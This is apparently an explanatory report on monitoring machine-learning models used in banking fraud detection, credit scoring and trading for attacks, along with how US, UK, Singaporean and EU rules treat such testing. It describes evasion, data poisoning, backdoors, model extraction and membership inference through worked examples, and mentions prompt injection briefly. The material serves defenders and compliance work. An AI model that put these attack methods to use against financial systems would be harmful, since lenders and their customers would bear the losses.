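# Continuous vulnerability monitoring of AI systems used in trading, credit risk and fraud detection

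## The three kinds of system and how each can be attacked

Banks, lenders and trading firms use machine-learning models to decide, up to millions of times a day, which payments to block, whom to lend to and what to buy or sell. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from past examples, such as old card payments marked as fraudulent or genuine. Because these decisions move money, some people gain when they are wrong. A model vulnerability is a weakness in a model, its data or its surrounding software that someone could exploit to cause a wrong or harmful result or extract protected information. Continuous monitoring means checking the system on a schedule or in real time for as long as it is in use, rather than only once before launch.

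Fraud detection is the most common of the three uses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 203 fintechs (young, technology-based finance firms) and 149 traditional institutions for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the firms that responded, 57% were at least piloting AI in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk and underwriting. For trading and portfolio work, the figure was 42% among traditional institutions and 40% among fintechs. Only 99 of the 194 firms counted for fraud detection had fully deployed AI for it.

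British figures are higher because they cover AI of any kind. In total, 196 firms responded to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of them used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators cautioned that the two samples differ. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had firmwide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

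### Scores, thresholds and an illustrative bank

A fraud model takes in the details of a card payment (the amount, merchant, time, place and the card's recent history) and outputs a score that rises with the estimated risk of fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes this formally. A vector *x* encodes the payment, a label *y* marks it as fraud or genuine, and the model has to score *x* before anyone knows *y*. The bank chooses a decision threshold. Payments that score below it go through, and the rest trigger a block, an identity check or a review by an investigator.

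A credit model works the same way, but with data that changes more slowly. It uses an application form and records from a credit bureau (a company that collects repayment histories) to estimate the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The lender compares this score with a threshold to approve or refuse the application, and often uses it to set the interest rate and credit limit too.

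A trading model takes in prices, the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell) and sometimes news, and outputs a forecast or a target holding. The output triggers an order when it crosses a threshold, typically the point where the expected gain exceeds the cost of trading.

In all three kinds of system, a wrong score can trigger further actions before a person looks at it. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes chains in which a model's output sets off payment blocking, credit approval or portfolio rebalancing with little chance for anyone to step in. Firms are warier of AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that can take actions through software tools. DIGIT reports that at most 9% of the British firms expected to let agents trade, make payments or approve customer outcomes within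 a year.

The worked examples from here on use one invented bank, and all its figures are illustrative. Its fraud model scores 1,000,000 card payments a day, with these results:

| Illustrative bank, one day | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Let through | 200 | 997,800 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all true cases that the model catches, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are true cases, here 800 of 2,000, or 40%. Accuracy is nearly useless when fraud is this rare. This model classifies 99.86% of payments correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 200 missed frauds but also cause more false alarms, so recall usually rises as precision falls. The bank's credit model scores 2,000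 applications a day.

### Four kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) maintains a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. NIST classifies attacks by when they happen (during training or after deployment), what the attacker wants, and what the attacker controls and knows. These attacks test a model's robustness, which is how well it maintains its performance when someone deliberately alters its inputs.

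An evasion attack changes the input to a deployed model so that it gives the wrong answer. Suppose a thief with a stolen card number wants $900 of goods. One $900 payment to an unfamiliar electronics shop would score above the threshold, but three $300 payments at a supermarket the cardholder often visits might not. Evasion methods can be simple, and a firm that tests only against the mathematically optimised attacks common in research papers may miss the ones criminals commonly use. NIST cites the identity-checking service ID.me, which in the second half of 2020 found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people to claim unemployment benefits. It also cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords), where attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used mathematical optimisation.

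Poisoning corrupts the data or labels a model learns from. A fraud ring could open a hundred accounts with a similar profile, take small loans, repay every one on time and wait for the lender to retrain its credit model. The new version would rate the profile as safe, and the ring could then borrow the maximum and disappear. A check for mislabelled records would find nothing, because every label was true when the lender recorded it. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model approve any application containing a trigger, such as an unusual loan amount.

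Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers to many queries. A dishonest loan broker might run thousands of slightly varied applicants through a lender's online quotation tool and train a model on the replies. A competitor would pay for such a copy. The broker can also search it, out of the lender's sight, for applications that the copy approves, and submit only those to the lender. This can work because an attack built on one model often works on another, which NIST calls transferability. Zeng and colleagues list studies that used transferability to attack trading agents and fraud detectors.

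Privacy attacks recover facts about the people in a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set, often by exploiting the model's unusually high confidence on examples it was trained on. If a lender trained a debt-collection model only on customers who had fallen behind on payments, learning that a neighbour's record was in the set reveals that the neighbour fell behind. Data reconstruction recovers parts of the records themselves.

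Systems built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model reads text placed by an attacker and treats it as an instruction.

### Who the attackers are, and when the firm learns the truth

Outsiders can mostly attack these systems without breaking in. Zeng and colleagues point out that attackers in finance often use legitimate channels, where they make payments, apply for credit and trade like anyone else. The three systems differ considerably in what attackers can see and change. They also differ in label delay, the time between a model's decision and when the firm learns whether it was right.

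The attacker of a fraud model is a card thief or, more often in serious cases, an organised group with a batch of stolen cards. The attacker chooses the amount, merchant and time of each payment, but normally sees only whether the payment went through, never the model's score. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes further limits. Many of the model's inputs are hidden from the attacker or outside the attacker's control, the supply of cards is limited, and the model treats each card differently because each has its own history. An investigator may also review a suspicious payment before the bank blocks the card, so an attacker whose payment succeeds does not yet know whether it went unnoticed. A test attack is feasible if it alters only what a real attacker could alter and leaves a valid record, so one that rewrites the cardholder's past year of purchases is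 not feasible.

The bank can also take days to block a compromised card. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that the operator of a real system had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days. The illustrative bank scores another 10 million payments in ten days.

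That delay affects the two measures in the table differently. Investigators review the 2,000 alerts quickly, so the bank knows its precision within days. It learns of the frauds it missed only when customers notice and complain, so its recall figure is always out of date. Successful attacks are among those missed frauds, so the bank learns of them late too.

Attacks on credit models can come from applicants who lie, rings that apply under invented identities, and brokers or dealers who submit applications for many customers. An applicant can change the stated income, the purpose and size of the loan, and the time of applying, but can't easily change a credit bureau's record. Applicants see the decision and the rate offered. Brokers are best placed to copy the model because they can compare hundreds of decisions.

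A lender can take months or years to find out whether a borrower will default. If the illustrative bank judges a loan by whether the borrower defaults in the first twelve months, its model will score 730,000 more applications before the first day's loans have all been judged. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates these two problems. Delay alone makes a performance estimate late, but when the model's own decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer does not remove the bias.

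The attacker of a trading model is another participant in the market. Anyone who pays for the data can see prices and order books, and anyone with an account can change them by placing, moving or cancelling orders. The attacker cannot see the model but can place orders meant to provoke a reaction and watch how the market responds. This can lose money, since somebody may trade against those orders. A forecast of the next minute's price can be checked a minute later, so label delay in the ordinary sense is short. However, the price does not show whether a bad forecast came from bad luck, a changed market or another trader's manipulation, and finding out can take a long investigation.

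Insiders and suppliers are a separate group of potential attackers in all three systems. An employee who can edit fraud labels, or a vendor who supplies the model file, may control things no outsider can access.

### Inaccuracy, attack and unused weakness

A model may have become inaccurate, be under attack, or have a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. These are different conditions, but people who monitor models often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

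A model can become less accurate without being attacked. If customers start shopping abroad or a recession changes who repays, a model trained on last year's data makes more mistakes. Drift is any change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, whatever its cause. NIST excludes inaccuracy that arises outside adversarial use from its attack vocabulary. The distinction matters in practice because retraining on fresh data is a sensible response to a recession but a very bad response to poisoning.

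An attack can leave the usual measures almost unchanged. Suppose a fraud ring finds a way to send the illustrative bank 300 extra fraudulent payments a day that all score below the threshold. The bank still flags 2,000 payments, of which 800 are frauds, so precision stays at 40%. Recall falls from 80% to about 62%, because the bank now catches 800 of 1,300 frauds. The extra payments make up 0.03% of traffic, too little to noticeably shift the overall spread of amounts or scores. The daily report looks normal for a week or more, until complaints come in.

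Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested fraud monitoring on a public set of about 590,000 card transactions. He introduced artificial changes and withheld the true labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. Monitoring that used only inputs and model outputs caught every change that altered the inputs, but none where the inputs kept their distribution and only their relation to fraud changed. Better tuning would not have helped, because those changes can't be detected without labels. The changes were synthetic, and real fraudsters rarely leave no trace in the inputs, though they have a strong incentive to try.

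A weakness that nobody has exploited produces even less evidence. For example, a fraud model might give low scores to small payments at petrol stations because its training data contained hardly any fraud there. Those scores are correct as long as no thief notices. Recall and precision can be perfect, and input distributions normal, until someone exploits the gap. Outcome data cannot reveal the weakness before then, however promptly the labels arrive, so someone has to look for it by deliberately attacking the model.

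A firm should test the model with attacks before launch, but a clean result shows only that the attacks the testers tried failed against that version. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support parts of cryptography, and that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences; a single team bypassed thirteen of them. Some methods can prove that a model resists certain attacks, but randomised smoothing, the most scalable of them, covers only changes to the input below a set size. A thief may be able to make larger changes by choosing a different shop and a different amount.

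Attackers also keep learning about a system after launch, from every declined payment and every quoted interest rate. NIST reports that recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to a model that reveals only its answers. For the reasons above, evasion is harder for a card thief than that laboratory figure suggests, but it may not be for a broker with a free quotation tool.

The model in use may no longer be the one that was tested. Banks retrain fraud models to keep up with new schemes, and each retraining uses data that the launch test never covered. The real poisoning cases that NIST collects include mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and doctored samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All of them happened after release, and the attackers relied on the models being updated with the data they sent.

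## What supervisors in the United States, Britain and Singapore expect

Bank supervisors in all three countries expect firms to keep checking a model after launch. Most of what they have written about models concerns inaccuracy, so a firm whose AI models are themselves a target has to combine it with what they have written about attackers, which mostly concerns computer systems in general.

### The American guidance of April 2026

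For fifteen years American banks used SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on model risk management, which is a bank's system for validating, monitoring and governing its models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced it. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. The OCC announced the same guidance to the national banks it supervises in *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, which also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

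The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The illustrative bank's fraud and credit models fit that definition, but fixed rules do not. A rule that blocks any payment over $5,000 from a new phone therefore falls outside the guidance, even though thieves can probe it just as they can probe the fraud model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually heavy exposure to models.

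They leave out generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank must therefore use its own general risk management to decide on controls for a language model that reads loan documents. Other machine-learning models remain in scope.

Two passages cover outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, which are both checks on a model in use. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, for example by counting how many approved borrowers defaulted. If the errors are large, or stay outside limits the bank has chosen, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected given changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". The bank chooses how often to report based on the model,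 its importance and the data available.

Every item on that list is a cause of drift. The agencies do not mention attackers, manipulated inputs or cybersecurity anywhere in the guidance. A bank could still apply the guidance to attacks, because the agencies suggest regularly assessing a model's limitations and having procedures for any issues that arise, and a tendency to miss disguised fraud is a limitation. They define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which is broad enough to cover the resulting losses. Extraction and privacy attacks are harder to include, since they can succeed while every decision the model makes is correct.

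SR 11-7 did not discuss attacks on machine learning either, but it told banks to let only approved people change model code and to log every change. These controls are a useful defence against a dishonest employee. The 2026 text has no equivalent. It also drops the expectation that banks review each model at least once a year, and says that the timing of validation varies with the model and its use.

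The guidance does not rule out a reporting schedule that lets an attack run for more than a month before any report covers it. Suppose the illustrative bank reports recall once a month and leaves out the latest ten days of payments, because customers are still reporting fraud on them. A ring begins sending 300 undetected fraudulent payments a day just after the cut-off for one report. The following month's report is the first to include any of them, and by then the ring has sent 12,000 payments in about 40 days. At $300 each, that is $3.6 million.

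The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, however, they say they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that loses millions through a weakness it never looked for therefore can't rely on that statement alone to protect it from supervisory action.

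In its spring 2026 risk report, the OCC lists data poisoning and cybersecurity threats among the challenges of more advanced AI, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the OCC also said in the report that banks would be better able to defend against AI-enabled attacks if they patched software promptly and used AI tools for vulnerability monitoring. When the agencies issued the April guidance, they also planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the guidance left out.

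### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for its bank examiners. The title comes from an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers everything the old one did, including fraud models as well as any hypothetical system more intelligent than people. The OCC notes that its April principles already apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, which makes the framework more applicable to generative and agentic models.

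Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes each of the sixteen components of the OCC's framework, which include cybersecurity, performance monitoring and testing. A bank's cybersecurity controls may extend across the life of the system and include the integrity of data and models, access rights, secure development and recovery. The bank may also count an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the set of points an attacker could use. An attacker can do less with an agent that can only read payment records than with one that can also release payments.

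The OCC suggests matching the measures, thresholds and escalation used in performance monitoring to the consequences of failure and how fast the system changes. It adds that monitoring may look at rare events that could cause serious harm as well as at average performance. This comes much closer to addressing attacks than anything in the April guidance, since an average would hide the ring's 300 extra payments a day.

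The guidance on testing is looser. How much and how often a bank tests, and how independent the testers are, may depend on how important the use is. The framework sets no minimum interval between tests.

The OCC deliberately uses "may" or "could" in nearly every suggestion in its framework. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess their own systems with the document and did not intend it to create regulatory expectations. Morrison Foerster nonetheless advise that it gives insight into what examiners may consider, so a compliance officer would reasonably read it as a list of likely questions. One of its more useful ideas is to rank systems by what they can do instead of how sophisticated they are. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions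 may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

### Binding duties in the United States

The binding rules on testing come from information security law, most of which predates the current concern with AI. The rule that applies to a firm depends on who licenses it.

| Rule | Firms covered | Testing required |
|---|---|---|
| New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500 | Firms that operate under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws | A penetration test at least once a year; automated scans as often as the firm's risk assessment calls for, and promptly after material system changes |
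| Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule | Non-bank lenders and many other finance companies | Effective continuous monitoring, or else a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment at least every six months |
| Federal banking agencies' information security guidelines | Banks, including national banks | Regular tests of key controls, as often as the bank's risk assessment calls for |

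New York's Department of Financial Services requires penetration tests, in which assessors try to break through a system's defences from both inside and outside the firm's network. It also requires vulnerability scans, which are automated searches for known flaws, such as an outdated software library. The department strengthened these duties in 2023, and the requirement for automated scans took effect in May 2025. Firms must also manually review systems that their scanners can't cover, track newly announced flaws, and fix what they find in order of risk. The smallest firms are exempt from the testing duties.

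Each April, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must either certify that the firm materially complied with the New York regulation during the previous year or acknowledge that it did not. This requirement gives a manager who needs a testing budget a stronger argument than any of the federal guidance on models. But national banks hold federal charters and generally fall outside the regulation, so most banks that receive the OCC's bulletins do not have to file in New York. They must follow the banking agencies' security guidelines, which the agencies can enforce despite the name.

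These rules protect information systems and customer data, so a typical test finds weaknesses in those. At the illustrative bank, a penetration tester might discover that a contractor's account can edit fraud labels, which would make poisoning easy, or that the loan quotation tool accepts unlimited automated queries, which would help someone copy the credit model. Neither a scanner nor a conventional penetration test would detect that the fraud model gives low scores to small payments at petrol stations, because a thief can exploit that gap by using a working card terminal in the normal way, without breaking into any system.

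New York's regulator has partly closed this gap through the risk assessment, which firms must review at least once a year. In an October 2024 letter on AI and cybersecurity, the department said firms should consider their own and their suppliers' use of AI, and any vulnerabilities in AI applications that could threaten their systems or data. The letter added no requirements. But the risk assessment determines how often a firm scans and what else it protects, so listing evasion or poisoning there gives the firm a documented reason to test for it. If the assessment omits these attacks, the firm can pass its annual penetration test even though nobody has tried them on its models.

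Credit models are also subject to Regulation B, a binding rule that implements the federal ban on discrimination in lending. A lender that wants to use an applicant's age in a credit score must periodically revalidate the scoring system to keep it predictive, but the rule does not require lenders to test it against attacks. Trading firms have separate duties under market-access rules.

### Britain

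The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so many smaller lenders and payment firms are outside its scope.

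SS1/23 has five principles. They cover how a firm identifies and ranks its models, governs them, develops and uses them, validates them independently, and limits the damage when they fall short. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because the output can be qualitative as well as quantitative. A language model that sorts customer complaints into categories could count as a model, and the PRA made no exception for generative AI.

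The PRA expects firms to test model performance against thresholds and to consider whether changes in products, customers or markets call for recalibrating or replacing the model. These expectations are much the same as those in the American guidance, and they also describe drift. SS1/23 comes closer to security with process verification, which means checking that each component works as intended and that input data are accurate and complete. Such checks might catch a tampered data feed, but they would not catch poisoning by a ring that really did repay its small loans.

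Although the PRA's statement is not a rule, each firm has to assess itself against the principles at least once a year and prepare a plan to fix any shortcomings. A named senior manager must take overall responsibility for model risk. If a firm falls badly short, the PRA can rely on its binding rules on risk management.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct towards customers and markets, has long said that it will not write AI-specific rules. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, firms welcomed that position but struggled to work out how existing rules applied to new uses. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) reported that the FCA published a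 review of AI in retail finance in July, after MPs had criticised regulators.

On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples come from its supervision, its contact with industry and its testing schemes, in which firms can try out AI with the regulator's support. LawFuel lists three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The Consumer Duty is a binding obligation to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Latham & Watkins expect supervisors to examine AI more closely, and advise firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

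Operational resilience is the area of supervision most relevant to attacks on models, and it already has binding rules. British banks must identify their important business services, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. If a bank's card payments depend on a fraud model, one such scenario is that thieves learn to evade the model. The bank would need to rehearse switching to simpler rules to find out whether it could do so without blocking thousands of genuine customers.

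The FCA went further on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. It had already warned that firms' existing security controls could not keep pace with the risks that new AI creates or exploits, as Hodge (2026) reported in *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*.

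### Singapore

Singapore has the widest guidance of the three countries, but it is not yet in force. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. They cover generative AI and agents and set no asset threshold, though each institution can adapt its approach to its own risks.

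The guidelines take effect in two stages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Requirements on oversight and risk management systems begin on 7 October 2027, and those on AI life-cycle controls and the firm's capabilities begin a year later. The November 2025 draft had proposed a single transition period of twelve months. That draft put evaluation, testing, monitoring and change management in the life-cycle group, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. If the final guidelines keep that grouping, the work that matters most for finding vulnerabilities has the latest deadline, October 2028.

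A firm has good reason to start its inventory earlier, because without one it can't know what it has to test. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) describes MAS's draft proposal that firms keep an accurate and current list of their AI uses, systems and models. In March 2026, MAS published a practical handbook with case studies, together with a consortium that included 24 banks, insurers and capital markets firms, according to Digital Policy Alert.

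Under the final guidelines, a firm is also accountable for AI that others develop or run for it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys fraud scores from a vendor therefore can't leave all questions about attacks to the vendor. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on possible further guidance on agents, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*.

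Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has issued guidelines on securing AI systems in every industry. CMS's *Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issues security guidelines for AI systems* lists the attacks the guidelines cover, including poisoning, evasion and probing a model to expose sensitive data. A bank could start its own tests with these attacks.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issues both guidelines and legally binding notices. A firm commits no offence by departing from a guideline, but MAS may consider the departure when it assesses the firm's risk. The notices on cyber hygiene require firms to apply security patches, protect administrator accounts and defend their networks. MAS's older technology guidelines recommend a penetration test at least once a year for any system directly accessible from the internet, which would include a loan quotation tool.

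### The dispute over flexible guidance

Supporters of the American approach argue that detailed rules for AI would soon be out of date. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, argues that no bank can fully validate a model whose behaviour changes after launch, whose inputs shift with the threats it faces, and whose users keep finding new purposes for it. On this view, the flexibility of SR 26-2 is an honest response to that difficulty. As the title suggests, banks still have to manage the risk.

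A second article in the newspaper, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that applying the old framework rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption, but objects that the agencies removed the framework for these systems without replacing it. Examiners can still ask a bank how it monitors and tests generative AI, because regulators can still act against unsafe practices, and the bank has to guess what answer would satisfy them. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule, although it was labelled guidance. Banks may therefore reasonably doubt that the new label will protect them.

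The supporters are right about methods. A regulator that had listed approved attack tests in 2023 would have missed most of what a bank should now try against an AI agent. Their argument is much weaker against requiring tests at a minimum frequency or after certain events. New York requires a penetration test every year and a scan after each material change, but leaves the techniques to the firm. A similar duty to attack-test important models every year and after each significant retraining would not go out of date when attackers changed their methods. However, some banks would do only the minimum, and a small lender with one simple model might spend money on tests it hardly needs.

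Some evidence suggests that broad expectations lead firms to write policies more readily than to monitor their systems. In the Bank of England survey described earlier, far more firms had AI policies or standards than reported ongoing monitoring. The survey can't show that firmer rules would have narrowed the gap, and some of those firms may have had little AI worth monitoring. But a firm can easily show a written policy to a supervisor who has asked for nothing more specific, and none of the three countries' general guidance on models sets a deadline for banks to test their own fraud models by attacking them.

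## What European Union law requires

The European Union has gone further than the American, British and Singaporean supervisors. Its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law and requires certain systems to withstand attacks, including poisoning and evasion. These systems include credit models that score individuals, but not fraud or trading models. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers all three as information technology and requires testing at fixed intervals, though the tests it lists are mostly aimed at conventional software weaknesses. The AI Act also applies to a foreign company that supplies a system for use in the EU or whose system's output is used there.

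### Which systems the AI Act covers

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(b) of the annex covers AI meant to judge an individual's creditworthiness or produce their credit score, but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. It does not cover models that score only companies, and the annex does not mention trading. If the illustrative bank operated in the EU, its fraud model would not be high-risk, but its credit model would be if it scored individuals.

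A provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, can exempt a listed system that does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. Credit models can't use this exemption. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), it is never open to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their economic situation or reliability. A tool that only turns scanned payslips into text might qualify, but not if it formed part of a larger system whose combined output materially influenced the lending decision. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026).

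The boundary between credit and fraud is less clear. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) asks how far the fraud exception goes, and application fraud is a difficult case. A lender might use a model to detect invented identities among loan applicants. The exception should apply if the lender uses the output only to send suspicious applications to an investigator. The lender's case is much weaker if the same output also raises the interest rate, because the model is then helping to judge creditworthiness.

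Life and health insurance pricing is also on the high-risk list, but without a fraud exception. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that an insurer's fraud detection falls outside the category only if it is properly a separate system with its own intended purpose. A lender could sensibly apply the same test and keep its fraud and credit models separate, each with its own documentation.

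The Commission also gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its own legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm is not acting for the police, so the system is not high-risk under the annex's law-enforcement heading. A bank in the same position could rely on similar reasoning.

All of this guidance is provisional. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), it extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

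### Article 15 and attacks on credit models

Article 15 contains the technical requirements. Its first paragraph, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life, so passing a test before launch is not enough to comply.

The fourth paragraph mainly covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup plans as one remedy. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. Credit models are prone to this because a lender has repayment records only for the applicants it approved.

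The fifth paragraph covers deliberate attacks. Where appropriate, a system must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on its training data (data poisoning), attacks on pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to make it err (evasion), and confidentiality attacks. The Act does not define confidentiality attacks, but its introductory recitals mention membership inference, and the term plausibly covers model extraction too.

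The Act therefore uses "robustness" mainly for accidents and puts deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity", whereas machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) aims to connect the two vocabularies. The mismatch can mislead a buyer, because a vendor may truthfully report good robustness after testing only for missing fields and noisy data, not attacks.

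The fifth paragraph also begins by requiring systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs, a phrase that fits finance badly. A loan applicant who misstates their income is authorised to use the application form, and an employee who edits labels is arguably not a third party. The later list of attacks is not limited to unauthorised third parties and covers any input designed to cause a mistake, so a lender would be unwise to leave dishonest applicants and staff out of its tests because of the opening phrase.

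Providers have to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Under Article 13 the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. A bank that buys a credit model can ask which attacks the provider used in those tests.

### Monitoring by the provider and by the user

Article 72 requires the provider to run a documented monitoring system after launch, in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. A provider that tracks only default rates and drift therefore lacks the evidence Article 72 requires. The Act sets no minimum frequency for this work.

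Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report relevant information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a credit model. The illustrative bank judges each loan after twelve months, so if it kept logs for only six, it would delete them before it learned which approvals had gone wrong.

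A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer. A bank that buys one is normally only the deployer, but it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

The Act makes allowance for financial institutions that already follow EU rules on internal governance, and the allowance is larger for deployers:

- As a deployer, a bank meets the Article 26 monitoring duty by complying with those governance rules. It keeps the logs as part of the records it already has to hold.
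- As a provider, a bank can use the same rules to satisfy most of the Act's requirements for a quality management system. It must still carry out the Act's risk management, Article 72 monitoring and serious-incident reporting.
- It may build the Article 72 work into its existing monitoring, provided the result gives equivalent protection.

The allowance for deployers leaves a gap because governance rules require sound internal controls only in general terms. A bank can comply without anyone testing whether a model it has bought can be deceived. The vendor remains responsible under Articles 15 and 72 but can't see the applications the bank receives. A bank that wants the vendor to look for attacks should therefore include the sharing of that information in the contract.

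National financial supervisors will generally enforce these duties for regulated institutions. Fines for breaching Article 15 or 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and postponed them. Articles 15 and 26 will now apply to credit models from 2 December 2027. The legislators attributed the delay to missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

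Article 72 is in a different chapter, and the amendments give it no new date. Formally, it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the clause that classifies credit models as high-risk does not take effect until December 2027, so Article 72 should start to apply to those models then. The Commission was due to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, which leaves firms three months to use it before the December date.

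Under the amended Article 111, a system already in use before the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified that the date of the first unit determines whether a system counts as already in use. If a vendor's scoring product went live at one lender in 2026, the vendor can keep supplying the same design to other lenders in 2028 without taking on the new duties. A bank buying a credit model in 2028 should therefore ask whether the vendor is bound by Article 15 or only says it complies.

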